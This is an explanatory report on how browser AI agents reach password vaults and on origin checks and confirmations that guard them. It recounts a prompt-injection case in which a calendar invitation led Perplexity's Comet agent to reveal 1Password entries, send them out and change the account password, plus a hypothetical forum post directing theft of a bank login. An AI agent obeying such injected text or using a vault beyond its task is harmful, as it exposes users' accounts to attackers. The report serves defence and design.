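# Origin checks and user confirmation before an AI agent reveals stored passwords

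## Browser agents, web origins and password vaults

A browser agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions in a web browser, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and ordinary software carries them out. People give these agents tasks such as shopping or collecting documents, often on sites where they have already logged in. Many of those people also use a password manager, whose encrypted store, called a vault, opens in the same browser. The agent can then often reach the user's secrets, meaning any stored values that grant access, such as passwords, one-time codes, API keys that identify one program to another, and recovery keys for lost accounts. Text on a web page can mislead the agent into fetching a secret that the user never asked for.

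Software makers respond with gates, which block an action until a stated condition is met. An origin check compares the site a secret belongs to with the site about to receive it. A confirmation describes one action to a person, who approves or refuses it before it happens. Both borrow from older work on web security, which developed when only scripts and people acted in a browser.

### How a browser agent works

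*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) divides an agent into the language model and the harness, which is the code around the model. The harness first shows the model the page, either as text or as a screenshot. The text may come from the DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, or from the accessibility tree, a similar structure meant for screen readers. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) also lists hybrids that combine text and screenshots. With text, the harness numbers each element, and the model replies with an action and an element's number, such as "click 1582". With a screenshot, the model gives coordinates. The harness performs the action on the live page, captures the result, and starts the loop again.

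Information the agent has seen can remain available to it in later steps. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interaction history" for the accumulated record of the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses at each step. A password that appears on one site at the third step may therefore still be in the model's context at the thirtieth, on a different site.

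The agent also inherits the user's logins. After a site checks a password, it gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser sends back with each later request so that the user does not have to log in again each time. The period for which the site accepts the token is called a session. The security firm Trail of Bits found in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that current agentic browsers automatically reuse these cookies for requests that the agent starts.

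Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. All seven gave answers that drew on the page as the user saw it, including personal content, though ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode did so only after the testers had switched it to a logged-in state. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome also read out what the testers had typed into a password field, so the dots that hide a password from onlookers do not reliably hide it from an agent.

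### Origins and the same-origin policy

Browsers keep sites apart by origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin as three parts of a web address: the scheme (`http` or `https`), the host name, and the port, a number that identifies one service on that host. Two addresses share an origin only if all three parts are identical. If an address omits the port, the browser assumes 443 for `https` and 80 for `http`. The pairs below use an imaginary electricity company.

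| First address | Second address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://power.example/login` | `https://power.example/invoices` | Yes | Only the path differs |
| `https://power.example/` | `https://power.example:443/` | Yes | 443 is the default port |
| `https://power.example/` | `http://power.example/` | No | Different scheme |
| `https://power.example/` | `https://www.power.example/` | No | Different host name |
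| `https://power.example/` | `https://power.example:8443/` | No | Different port |

Barth explains that the scheme must match because an attacker who can tamper with unencrypted traffic could otherwise alter the `http` version of a site and use it to attack the encrypted version. The full host name must match because different people may run different hosts under one domain. For example, a university's students might publish pages on its main host while the grading system has its own host.

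An origin can be too coarse a unit because it identifies the site that served a page but is a poor guide to who wrote the content. At the same university, all student pages on the main host share one origin. On a web forum, a stranger's post has the same origin as the owner's text. Advertising and other outside code make the source of content even harder to identify. On 1,270 real web pages, Iqbal found that the browser's standard bookkeeping credited 58.7% of third-party elements to the site that hosted them.

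Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin may not read data that belongs to another. Suppose a user has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in the next. The attacker's script cannot read or change the bank's page, and it cannot get the bank's cookies. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that this holds even if the attacker's page embeds the bank's page in a frame. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, the aim is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

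Barth's standard generally forbids reading from another origin but permits sending to it, because a browser that blocked all cross-origin requests would also break ordinary links. The policy prevents a hostile script from reading the bank's page, but a separate check is needed to stop a user or an agent from typing the bank password into a form on the wrong site.

The policy also does not restrict a person who copies text from one tab and pastes it into another. Wang and colleagues draw the line between manual and automated data flows. A person who pastes an account number into an accountant's form knows about the transfer and authorizes it by making it. A script can make the same transfer without anyone knowing, so the browser needs to stop only the script.

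A browser agent moves data the way a person does, by reading it on one page and typing it on another. No script reaches across origins, so the browser's origin check never runs. But the transfer is as automatic as a script's, and the user may not know about it. Wang and colleagues found that existing agentic browsers frequently carry data across origins, in some cases with no attacker involved.

### Locked vaults and open sessions

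While a password vault is locked, the device stores its entries only in encrypted form, so neither the user nor an agent can read them. The user typically unlocks it by typing a master password or touching a fingerprint reader, which gives the password manager the key to decrypt entries. The password manager will then show, copy or fill entries on request until the vault locks again, which may happen after a period of inactivity, when the browser closes, or when the user locks it.

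An unlocked vault means that someone authenticated as the user earlier, perhaps at nine in the morning, but it doesn't identify who is requesting the bank password at three in the afternoon. Website sessions have the same limitation, because a valid cookie doesn't indicate who decided to make a given click.

For most of the web's history this shortcut did little harm. Iqbal points out that the web's security model depends on a human being behind each action. Browsers block pop-ups until the user clicks something, ask the user before a site may turn on the camera, and show the site's address for the user to read. These protections assume that the user performs the actions and sees the pages. An agent in the browser breaks that assumption, but the session still treats the agent's actions as the user's. An unlocked vault can behave the same way, as researchers showed when they led the agent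 in Perplexity's Comet browser into a 1Password vault.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model complies. This is the indirect form of the attack, in which the attacker has no access to the system but leaves text where the system will read it. On the web, such text can appear in malicious sites, third-party content in frames, and user-contributed material such as reviews, according to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025).

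The cause is that a language model receives its instructions and the untrusted page as one run of text and predicts what comes next. A database engine, by contrast, can keep commands separate from the data they operate on, and programmers eventually learned to enforce that separation. Developers can train a model to favor the user's instructions, or mark the page's text as data. David C accepts that such methods lower the risk but doubts that anyone will ever eliminate it.

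He proposes an older concept, the confused deputy, as the better guide. A confused deputy is a program that someone leads into using its own authority for them. The name comes from Hardy's short 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had given its compiler permission to write files in a system directory, where the compiler kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it did, and let it overwrite the records.

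Every check in this story worked as designed. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who had started it, with no way to specify which one to use. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant access to it. If the user had needed to supply a capability for the output file, he could not have named the billing file, because he had no capability for it.

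A browser agent closely resembles the compiler. The user gives it authority, in the form of cookies and perhaps an open vault, but suggestions for using that authority may come from any page it reads. Hardy could repair his compiler, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should put fixed, non-AI limits on what a misled model can do. Iqbal similarly assumes that an attacker can talk the model into anything, and asks what the surrounding code will then permit.

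One strict rule that follows from this way of thinking is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. David C credits the rule to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that had read a stranger's forum post would then lose access to the vault for as long as the post could influence it. The rule is sound but restrictive, since reading strangers' pages while logged in is much of what people want browser agents for. Gates are a looser compromise in which the agent keeps its access but particular actions have to pass a check.

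### Three sources of harm

A hostile page is the most discussed source of harm, and it can succeed without an injected instruction if it looks like a real site. Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers built a counterfeit Walmart shop and sent Comet there to buy an Apple Watch. On some attempts the agent entered the user's stored address and card details and paid within seconds, without asking the user.

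An agent can leak data from one site to another without an attacker being involved. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize a page and write the summary into a text box on it. The page embeds a frame from another site, and the agent summarizes everything in view, so the outer site receives data from the embedded one. *Building Browser Agents* (2025), which draws on experience of running a browser agent in production, warns that a single wrong action can do irreversible damage. Leaking a password is an example, because the recipient may use it before the user changes it.

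On a compromised device, malicious software running with the user's rights may record the master password as the user types it, copy entries out of an unlocked vault, or click "approve" on the user's behalf. Iqbal's design explicitly assumes that the user, the browser and the harness are uncompromised, and any confirmation window drawn on the same machine depends on much the same assumption. Parker reasonably presents Chrome's confirmations as protection against model mistakes and hostile input, but malware that controls the browser can bypass them.

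### An invoice, a bank and a forum

Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch last month's invoice from power.example. The vault has been unlocked since the morning and holds logins for power.example and bank.example. The agent cannot find the invoice page, so it looks for advice on forum.example, where one post contains an injected instruction to collect the user's bank login and enter it in a reply. All three sites use `https` and the default port, but their host names differ, so they are three separate origins.

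The errand requires the agent to enter only the power.example login, and only on power.example. If the agent obeys the post, a hostile page has caused the harm. If it ignores the post but picks the wrong vault entry, or types the electricity password into the forum's search box, the harm comes from an honest mistake. If malware on the laptop copies both logins while the vault is open, the agent's behavior makes no difference.

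An origin check handles the first two cases well because in each, a login is about to reach a site it does not belong to. Suppose the post instead tells the agent to sign in at bank.example and make a payment. The check passes because the bank login is going to the bank's own site, even though the user asked only for an invoice.

### Authentication, authorization and confirmation

The altered post gets through because three questions are easy to confuse: who is acting (authentication), what that party may do (authorization), and whether the user wants this particular action now (confirmation).

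In the example, the user unlocked the vault in the morning by typing the master password. The user is authorized to use both logins, and the agent, working in the user's browser, has the same permission unless something restricts it. Neither the vault nor the bank therefore has any information that would make a sign-in at bank.example look wrong. Only asking the user to confirm would reveal that the user has no reason to sign in there this afternoon.

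Confirmation cannot replace authentication or authorization. A colleague using the owner's unlocked laptop can press "approve", which confirms the request without authenticating the owner. An employee may also want an agent to use a company password on a site the company has prohibited, but the employee's approval does not authorize that use. Chrome's design separates some of these checks. According to Parker, the model has no direct access to stored passwords, and the agent must ask the user before Chrome signs in to a site through Google Password Manager.

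## Revealing a password versus using it unseen

To fetch the invoice in the example above, the agent needs power.example to receive the password, but it does not need to know the password. A password manager can either reveal the password for the agent to read and type in, or fill it into the login form directly. A revealed password stays in the agent's context for the rest of the task, where an injected instruction can cause the agent to leak it. If the password manager fills the form while the agent is not observing the page, the password never enters the agent's context.

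### What an agent can do with an open vault

An unlocked vault allows other actions besides filling and revealing passwords. The table below ranks the main actions from least to most dangerous, assuming a page has misled the agent into performing them.

| Action | Who holds the secret afterwards | Can the user undo the harm? | Accounts exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List item names | Nobody new, though the agent learns which accounts exist | No, but the harm is small | None directly |
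| Fill | The site that receives the password and, briefly, anything that can read the page | Mostly, by changing the password | One |
| Copy | The clipboard and any program that can read it | Mostly, if the user changes the password before anyone uses it | One per copy |
| Reveal | The agent, the company that runs its model, and anyone the agent sends the password to | Only in part: a new password stops later use but reverses nothing already done | One per reveal |
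| Export | Anyone who obtains the exported file | Only by changing every password in it | Every account in the file |
| Change the vault's own password or read its recovery key | The attacker, who may be able to lock the user out | Perhaps not at all | Every account in the vault, including later additions |

Even without passwords, a list of entries can reveal which bank and clinic a person uses, and the person cannot undo that disclosure.

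An ordinary fill puts the password in the page, so it is low-risk only if the agent does not read the page while the password is there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found two agents that would read out the contents of a password field. For such an agent, filling a password on a page it is reading amounts to revealing the password.

Once a password is copied to the clipboard, the password manager can no longer restrict it to the site it belongs to. The agent can paste it into the reply box on forum.example, and other software may be reading the clipboard as well. *Passwords Are Meant to Be Secret* (Gautam, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) cites a security firm's count of 111 malicious Chrome extensions that took screenshots, read the clipboard or recorded keystrokes, with more than 32 million downloads in total.

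A revealed password enters the agent's context, which usually goes to the servers of the company that runs the model. The password may also end up in stored prompts and logs. The harm from a single reveal depends on the secret. A one-time code expires within a minute or so, but someone with the password to an email account can use it to get into many other accounts, because other sites send their password-reset links there.

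Editing an entry can also be risky. A password manager uses the website saved with a password to determine where it may fill that password, so an agent that changed the website field could cause the password to be filled on the wrong site later.

### How Comet reached a 1Password vault

In September 2025 Perplexity and 1Password announced a partnership to integrate the password manager into Comet. The announcement prompted Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security products for AI agents, to investigate. The group reported its findings to both companies in October and November 2025 and published them on 3 March 2026 (Zenity Labs, 2026).

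The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* describes a demonstration in which the user asked Comet only to deal with a calendar invitation, but text in the invitation misled the agent. The agent opened the user's 1Password account in the browser, searched the entries, revealed passwords and sent them to the attacker. In a more severe version, it changed the account password and collected the user's email address and Secret Key, a code that 1Password requires along with the account password to sign in on a new device. An attacker with all three could take over the account.

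No check stopped the agent between the invitation and the passwords. 1Password's browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default, and when the agent opened 1Password.com, the extension signed it in automatically. 1Password later explained in an advisory that the sign-in page requests authentication details from the extension, which supplies them only if the request comes from a host name on a fixed list of 1Password's own sites. This check could not stop the agent because it had opened the real 1Password.com, and the extension had no way to detect that the user had never meant to go there. Inside the web vault, the agent could reveal a password with an ordinary click, as the user could.

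The Decoder notes that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, would have prevented the account takeover but not the theft of individual entries. This is presumably because the attacker would have had to sign in, while the agent was already signed in.

### Whether anyone bypassed a control

Hall and Sen (2026) wrote in 1Password's *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* on 30 January that the attack did not break the product's cryptography, authentication model or vault design. They say the agent stayed within an existing session and did only what a signed-in user could do. They describe the problem as a risk of the wider ecosystem of AI-assisted browsing.

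Zenity Labs acknowledges that the theft and takeover it describes succeed without directly exploiting the password manager, and it reports 1Password's view that the root cause is how Perplexity's browser lets its agent act. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, instead emphasizes trust in the agent, calling the case an "agent trust failure" that exposes whatever access the agent has inherited. In CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*, Stav Cohen, who worked on the research, argues more precisely that an ordinary browser needs the user's explicit permission to reach something like a local file, while an agentic browser lets the agent infer whether the user's request calls for that access.

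1Password's claim is accurate but narrower than what a user would want to know. There was no control between the open session and the readable password for the agent to bypass. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file in much the same way, even though every existing check worked correctly.

Hall and Sen also note that an agent would still face limits in the extension, which fills a login only on the sites saved with it, handles one item at a time, and has no command to export the whole vault. These limits apply mainly to the extension, but the agent did its damage in the web vault, where it could read entries without filling anything. Having to handle entries one at a time also hinders a program less than a person, and an attacker who takes over the account does not need an export command.

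### What the companies changed

Perplexity's main fix was a block in Comet's code that prevents the agent from opening the local files. Zenity found a way around the first version, and Perplexity shipped another fix in February 2026. The researchers praised the approach because it treats the agent as untrusted and does not rely on the language model to enforce the block.

Zenity Labs states that Perplexity had addressed the underlying problem in the browser before publication. But The Decoder reported in March 2026 that users had to configure 1Password's new protections and Comet's list of blocked sites manually, and that anyone who had left the settings alone remained exposed. The table includes later changes.

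| Protection | Available from | Does the user have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Comet's block on local files | By February 2026 | No |
| A list of sites that Comet's agent may not use | By March 2026 | Yes |
| Confirmation before 1Password fills a login | August 2025 | Yes |
| A setting to stop automatic sign-in to 1Password.com | December 2025 | Yes at first; by late July 2026 1Password had disabled the function for everyone |
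| No automatic sign-in while an agent session has the extension locked down | August 2026 | No |
| A block on pasting the Secret Key into a website | August 2026 | No |

The option to confirm a fill is older than the Comet report. 1Password introduced it in response to clickjacking, in which a deceptive page gets a user to click on something other than what they see. Hall and Sen recommend such prompts for contact details and credit cards, and mention that some users may also want them for logins. A prompt before filling would not have protected the passwords in the Comet case, because the agent revealed them without needing to fill them.

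The setting for automatic sign-in, which 1Password (2025) announced in its December release notes, controlled the right step, but the function stayed on unless a user found the setting and turned it off. In July 2026 a customer noticed that the function had disappeared and asked on the company's forum whether 1Password had removed it (hegguardo, 2026, *'Unlock 1Password.com using the extension' function missing*). An employee replied on 28 July that the company had temporarily disabled it while completing further work. Support staff had told the customer that this work concerned additional safeguards and that the team hoped to bring the function back.

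Two weeks later, *1Password in the browser 8.12.32* (1P_SimonH, 2026) announced that the extension would no longer sign in to 1Password.com automatically during an "Agentic Mode" session, a locked-down state for when an agent controls the browser. If the general function returns, this narrower rule should still cover the agents that trigger the mode. 1Password's instructions describe the mode as starting when Anthropic's Claude takes control, so it may not protect Comet users.

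An unrelated report led 1Password to tighten the same function in another way. The extension's list of trusted host names had included some that served marketing pages written on other companies' platforms. An attacker who compromised such a page could have asked the extension for authentication details. 1Password describes the scenario as hypothetical and found no sign of a compromise, but it cut the list to the pages that handle sign-in and added a matching check on its servers.

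The user still decides how long the extension stays unlocked. Hall and Sen suggest setting a shorter timeout and locking the extension before browsing untrusted content. That advice is hard to follow with a browser agent because the user often does not know in advance which pages the agent will visit.

### How 1Password for Claude fills a login

SiliconANGLE's *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes two poor options users had before password managers supported agents. When an agent reached a login page, the user could paste the password into the agent's context or stop and log in by hand each time. 1Password for Claude, launched on 16 July 2026, offers an alternative by connecting the password manager to Anthropic's agent. 1Password has published the integration's design in unusual detail.

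Before the first use, 1Password's desktop app checks the connecting program's digital signature to confirm that it is Anthropic's Claude app, and the user approves the pairing. Each agent session then gets its own cryptographic keys. 1Password's browser extension rejects any request that does not prove possession of a session's keys, because any other extension could try to contact it.

1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for access. The desktop app shows the user a prompt, and the user approves the suggested login, chooses another or refuses.
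2. The desktop app encrypts the approved login and sends it to the 1Password extension. A small relay program on the same Mac carries the message but cannot read or alter it, because only the app and the extension have the keys.
3. The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk. Claude receives only the entry's title, the username or email address, and the websites saved with it.
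4. Claude triggers the fill and stops reading and tracking the page.
5. The extension checks that the page matches a website saved with the login, fills in the password, submits the form and verifies that the submission really happened.
6. If the submission succeeded, the password has left the page by the time Claude looks again. If it failed, the extension clears every value it filled in and only then reports the failure.

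Logins often fail, for example because a site is slow or a button doesn't respond, and the password then stays in the form. Without clearing the form, Claude would resume on a page with a readable password. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* adds that 1Password checks the page for exposed credentials after filling the form.

The extension discards the login when the agent reports that its task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at the latest. Nine hours is longer than the eight-hour unlock in the Comet case, but that unlock gave Comet's agent a way into the whole vault. Here the agent can use only the entries that the user approved for one session, and it can have them filled but cannot read their passwords.

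In the invoice example, Claude could sign in at power.example and then read the hostile post on forum.example without having the electricity password to put in a reply. But this protection depends on Claude's own software to stop viewing the page while the real password is briefly in it. 1Password can verify which program it is dealing with, but it has to trust that program to stop viewing the page. The site's scripts can also read the password during that moment, a risk that 1Password accepts as part of any login.

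### Removing the extension's own buttons

A password manager normally adds its own controls to web pages, such as a menu of suggested logins beside a password field or an offer to save a new login. An agent that operates the page can click these controls, and would then use the vault without going through the request and the prompt.

Agentic Mode closes this route. While an agent drives a tab, the extension removes its suggestions, save prompts and notifications from the page, so the agent can use 1Password only through the approved request. Anthropic says the mode is on by default and works even for people who have never connected the two products. This clearly improves on the settings that followed the Comet report, because it protects users who have never heard of the problem.

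The mode also inconveniences the user. 1Password says in its technical description that the mode applies only to the tab the agent controls, but warns in its set-up instructions that, while the mode is on, the user must close Claude's group of tabs before working with the extension or signing in to other sites with it. This may be a nuisance for someone who lets an agent work in the background for an hour, and the obvious workaround, copying passwords by hand from the desktop app, puts them on the clipboard.

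### Chrome, Browserbase and 1Password for Agents

Chrome also keeps stored passwords away from its agent, Gemini, as Parker described, but its permissions last longer than 1Password's. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Chrome keeps a list of sites that the user has allowed Gemini to sign in to automatically, and the user can review it and delete entries. Gemini can keep signing in to a listed site on later days unless the user remembers to remove that site, whereas 1Password grants access for one session and asks again in the next.

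Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can also work through the user's own Chrome. Google says the agent then has access to every site the user is signed in to and, with permission, can use saved logins on other sites. Where the user is already signed in, the agent doesn't need a password, so hiding it makes no difference.

Browserbase runs browsers for AI agents on remote machines, so the login form and the user's vault are in different places. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Nancy Wang, 2025) describes how 1Password connected the two in October 2025. The user approves a request on their own device, and an encrypted channel carries the login to a 1Password extension in the remote browser, which fills the form. A user with two Amazon accounts chooses between them in the prompt. 1Password says that the login reaches neither the language model nor Browserbase's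 logs, but the password must still be readable on the remote machine when the extension fills the form. 1Password for Claude keeps every message that carries a password on the user's own Mac, whereas Browserbase users must also trust Browserbase's computers.

In October 2026, 1Password extended the approach to agents from several other companies under the name 1Password for Agents (Hale, *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you*, 25 October 2026). Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* lists Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and ChatGPT Work, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, Anthropic's Claude Duet and an agent from a company called Town. An agent that reaches a login page identifies itself to 1Password with its own digital key. 1Password shows the user which agent is asking and why, and fills in the form if the user approves. Access covers only the approved items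 and ends with the session.

Engadget reports that the agent cannot see even usernames, whereas 1Password says that the agent receives a username or email address in the Claude integration. The difference is minor for security, but it suggests that the products do not all work exactly the same way. *1Password Now Has A Tool For Logging Agents Into Your Accounts* (2026) reports that 1Password offers the tool on its Individual and Family plans, depending on region, device and sign-in method.

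### Keeping the real password out of the page

All of 1Password's integrations put the real password into the login form, if only briefly. In 2024, Gautam and colleagues designed a defense that keeps it out of the form entirely. They designed it to stop hostile scripts and browser extensions rather than AI agents, and they cite a study of 100,000 popular websites that found trackers collecting passwords from forms on at least 2 to 3% of pages.

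In this design, the password manager fills in a fake password and gives the browser the fake, the real password and the origin the real one belongs to. When the user submits the form, the browser searches the request for the fake just before sending it to the network, and swaps in the real password only if the request is going to the right origin. A script that reads the form gets the fake. So does another extension that inspects the outgoing request, because the swap happens after the last point where extensions can inspect it.

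The researchers built this into modified versions of Firefox and Bitwarden, an open-source password manager. They tested it on the 573 sites with login forms in a list of the 1,000 most popular, and logins worked on 554 (97%). On the rest, the password manager could go back to ordinary filling. They also wrote scripts and extensions that stole passwords from the unmodified software but not from the modified versions.

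Gautam and colleagues did not test AI agents, but the design would suit them. An agent could read the form throughout the login and would learn only the fake password. If it posted the fake on forum.example, the browser would detect the wrong origin and leave the fake unchanged. 1Password's sequence relies on the agent's software to stop looking at the right moment, which this design would not require.

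The design does not work if a site's script scrambles the password before sending it, because the browser then cannot find the fake in the request. A site that repeats submitted text back to the user might also return the real password to the page, though the paper describes mitigations. The largest obstacle is that a password manager cannot do the swap alone. Browsers used to let extensions change the contents of outgoing requests, but browser makers removed that ability and have not answered appeals to restore it for about a decade. The researchers therefore had to alter the browser itself, which took hundreds of hours.

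That obstacle is much lower for a company that makes both the browser and the agent. Google and Perplexity could build such a swap into their own products, while 1Password, which makes an extension, would need their help.

### Logins that still need a reveal

Filling works only on web forms. An agent signing in to a desktop program, a remote server or a database through a command line may have no extension to fill in the password. Some program must then receive the password in readable form, and the remaining question is which one.

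For such cases, 1Password offers developers a software kit that lets an agent's program read secrets from a vault while it runs, and service accounts, which are separate keys that open only chosen parts of the vault. With care, a developer can have the surrounding code fetch and use an API key without passing it to the language model, but careless code can print the key into the model's context. The vault releases the same secret in both cases and cannot stop the code from exposing it to the model.

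If the code must hold a secret, the remaining option is to make that secret less useful to anyone who steals it. ITPro's *AI agents are creating new identity security risks* reported in March 2026 that 1Password planned to start issuing agents limited-scope credentials, at the moment they need them, later that year. Two of the company's executives argued in the article that "authority shouldn't be decided once at login and then trusted all day". The eight-hour unlock that Zenity's researchers had just made public granted authority in more or less that way.

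Some web logins also fall outside the new tools. 1Password for Claude handles usernames, passwords and one-time codes, but it does not yet support passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that a device uses to answer a site's challenge. 1Password also warns that "Sign in with Google" and similar buttons may not work as intended. A reveal would not help with a passkey because there is nothing to type, so the user has to take over and sign in. If the site also accepts a password, an impatient user may paste it into the chat.

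Sometimes a person needs to read a password, for instance to type the Wi-Fi password into a guest's phone. The agent can find the right entry, and the password manager can then show the password in its own window, outside the browser that the agent reads.

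## Checking which site gets a secret

A password manager that fills a form without showing the agent the password still has to choose the right form. 1Password for Claude and the fake-password design both compare the site a secret belongs to with the site about to receive it. When an agent requests a secret, its current task and the source of the text that prompted the request also matter.

### A rule with five inputs

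A full origin-aware authorization rule would use five inputs, shown here for the errand of fetching an invoice from power.example.

| Input | In the invoice errand |
|---|---|
| The secret | The power.example password |
| The origins saved with it | `https://power.example` |
| The receiving origin | The origin of the page or frame that contains the login form |
| The requesting agent session | The session the user started to fetch the invoice |
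| The content that prompted the request | The user's instruction, or text on some page |

The rule would release the secret only if:

- the receiving origin is one of the saved origins,
- the user has allowed this session to use this secret, and
- the request follows from the user's instruction rather than from text on an unrelated site.

If the origins don't match, the software should normally block the release outright, because a site rarely has a good reason to receive another site's password. If the session lacks permission, or the software cannot determine what prompted the request, the user can decide whether to release the password.

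The rule also covers the altered forum post, which tells the agent to sign in at bank.example and make a payment. The origins match, but the user never allowed this session to use the bank login, so the rule requires the user's approval.

Software can establish most of these inputs reliably. The password manager stores the saved origins, the browser has the page's address, and cryptographic keys can identify the session, as they do in 1Password for Claude. It is much harder to establish what content prompted an action, because nothing in a language model's output reliably shows which sentence caused a click. Chrome approximates this by checking whether an action suits the user's task. SOPGuard, a research system by Wang and colleagues, tracks which sites the data in an action came from.

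### How password managers match sites

1Password says that it matches logins to specific domains, as all password managers do. An older 1Password advisory, *Princeton’s CITP Research*, gives the example of a password saved for paypal.com, which the software will not fill at paypal.evil.com. The owner of evil.com can put any word in front of that domain, so a familiar name at the start of an address doesn't show who owns the site.

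A domain here means a name that someone registers, such as power.example, and every host name under it. Matching by domain is looser than matching by origin, which requires the exact host. The table shows the result of each kind of matching for a login saved at `https://power.example`.

| Page with the login form | Same origin? | Same domain? | Should the login go there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://power.example/login` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
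| `https://accounts.power.example` | No | Yes | Yes, if the company uses it for sign-in |
| `https://old-offers.power.example`, now under an attacker's control | No | Yes | No |
| `https://power.example.evil.example` | No | No | No |
| `https://power-billing.example`, the company's second site | No | No | Yes |

Matching by domain wrongly accepts the host that the attacker has taken over, while matching by origin wrongly rejects the company's real sign-in page. Both reject the second site until the user adds it to the entry.

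1Password acknowledges that a malicious subdomain (a host name under a genuine domain) may still expose a login. The company had taken a similar risk with the list of hosts its extension trusted for signing in to 1Password.com. When it shortened that list, it concluded that it should trust far fewer hosts to unlock an account than it controls.

Exact matching seems the better default for an agent. A wrong acceptance may expose the password, while a wrong rejection only makes the user answer one question, after which the password manager can save the additional address. The extra questions add little burden for a user of 1Password for Claude, who already approves each login the agent requests, though someone who signs in by hand twenty times a day might find them intolerable.

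### Shared hosts, frames and single sign-on

Some hosting services give each customer a host name, such as `alice.host.example` and `bob.host.example`. Exact matching keeps these customers apart, but simple domain matching would offer Alice's login on Bob's page. Software can prevent this with the Public Suffix List, which lists names under which unrelated parties can create their own, but only if the hosting service is on it. Other services separate customers only by path, as in `host.example/alice` and `host.example/bob`. Those pages share an origin, like the student pages in Barth's university example, so comparing origins cannot distinguish Alice's login form from one that Bob has built.

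A fake login form can pass an origin check if it is created by a script that the real site includes in its own page, because the script runs with that site's origin. Researchers at Princeton drew attention to scripts that create such forms and collect whatever a browser or extension fills in. To defend against this, 1Password fills only after the user takes some action, partly because, as it admits, browsers give imperfect information about where each part of a page came from. This defense weakens if an agent's click counts as the user's. The prompt in 1Password for Claude returns the decision to a person, who still can't easily tell whether a form on the right site is genuine.

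Embedded frames are easier to check because each frame has its own origin. 1Password fills a login in a frame only if the saved address matches the frame's origin. If an advertisement on power.example displays a login form from another origin, 1Password will not fill in the power.example login, even though the address bar shows power.example. On some legitimate sites, this check may also cause 1Password to fill only part of a form or none of it.

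1Password cannot check a credit card against a saved origin because a card does not belong to any site. Payment pages often put the card number and the security code in frames from different origins, so 1Password fills across them. For protection, it relies on a confirmation that it always shows for cards and that the web page cannot hide or cover. Names and addresses have no saved site either, but 1Password fills them without a confirmation unless the user turns one on.

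Single sign-on lets a user sign in to one site with an account from another. A user who clicks "Sign in with Example ID" on shop.example goes to id.example, signs in there, and returns with proof of identity that shop.example accepts. Only id.example receives the password, so an origin check can allow the real sign-in and block a fake Example ID form on shop.example.

When an agent uses id.example to sign in to shop.example, the origin check covers id.example, where the password goes, but doesn't cover shop.example, which receives the user's identity. An injected instruction could lead the agent to sign in to a site the user has never heard of, and the check would still pass. If the user is already signed in at id.example, there may be no password to check. A confirmation prompt for single sign-on therefore needs to show the user both sites.

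### The vault's own website

Origin matching is least useful on the password manager's own website, as the Comet demonstration showed. The sign-in details go to the vault's site, and the vault's server sends each revealed password to the vault's page, so every origin is correct even though the agent gets the password.

When a stored password is revealed, the recipient that matters is the agent, so the rule should treat the agent's context as a separate destination. No login has an agent's context among its saved origins, so the default should be to refuse. The user might override that for a single entry. The decision then depends on whether the user started this session to read this password and whether the user or a web page prompted the request.

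In August 2026, 1Password stopped automatic sign-in to 1Password.com during locked-down agent sessions, which comes close to this default. A browser can also block its agent from certain sites altogether. Roesner and Kohlbrenner mention that Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks. A vault's website is a strong candidate for blocking, since few tasks require an agent to visit it and one visit can expose every account.

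### What agents can read from other origins

A password manager can check only the secrets that it releases. An agent also reads account numbers, messages and invoices directly from web pages, and the browser controls which pages the agent may read and where it may type. Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington studied these controls in seven browsers. They built test pages on two domains and questioned each agent by hand. The table counts Atlas twice because its Agent Mode behaved differently.

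| Agent | Reads frames from other origins? | Reads tabs from other origins? | Types into pages at the user's request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | After permission to enter Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, through auto browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
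| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

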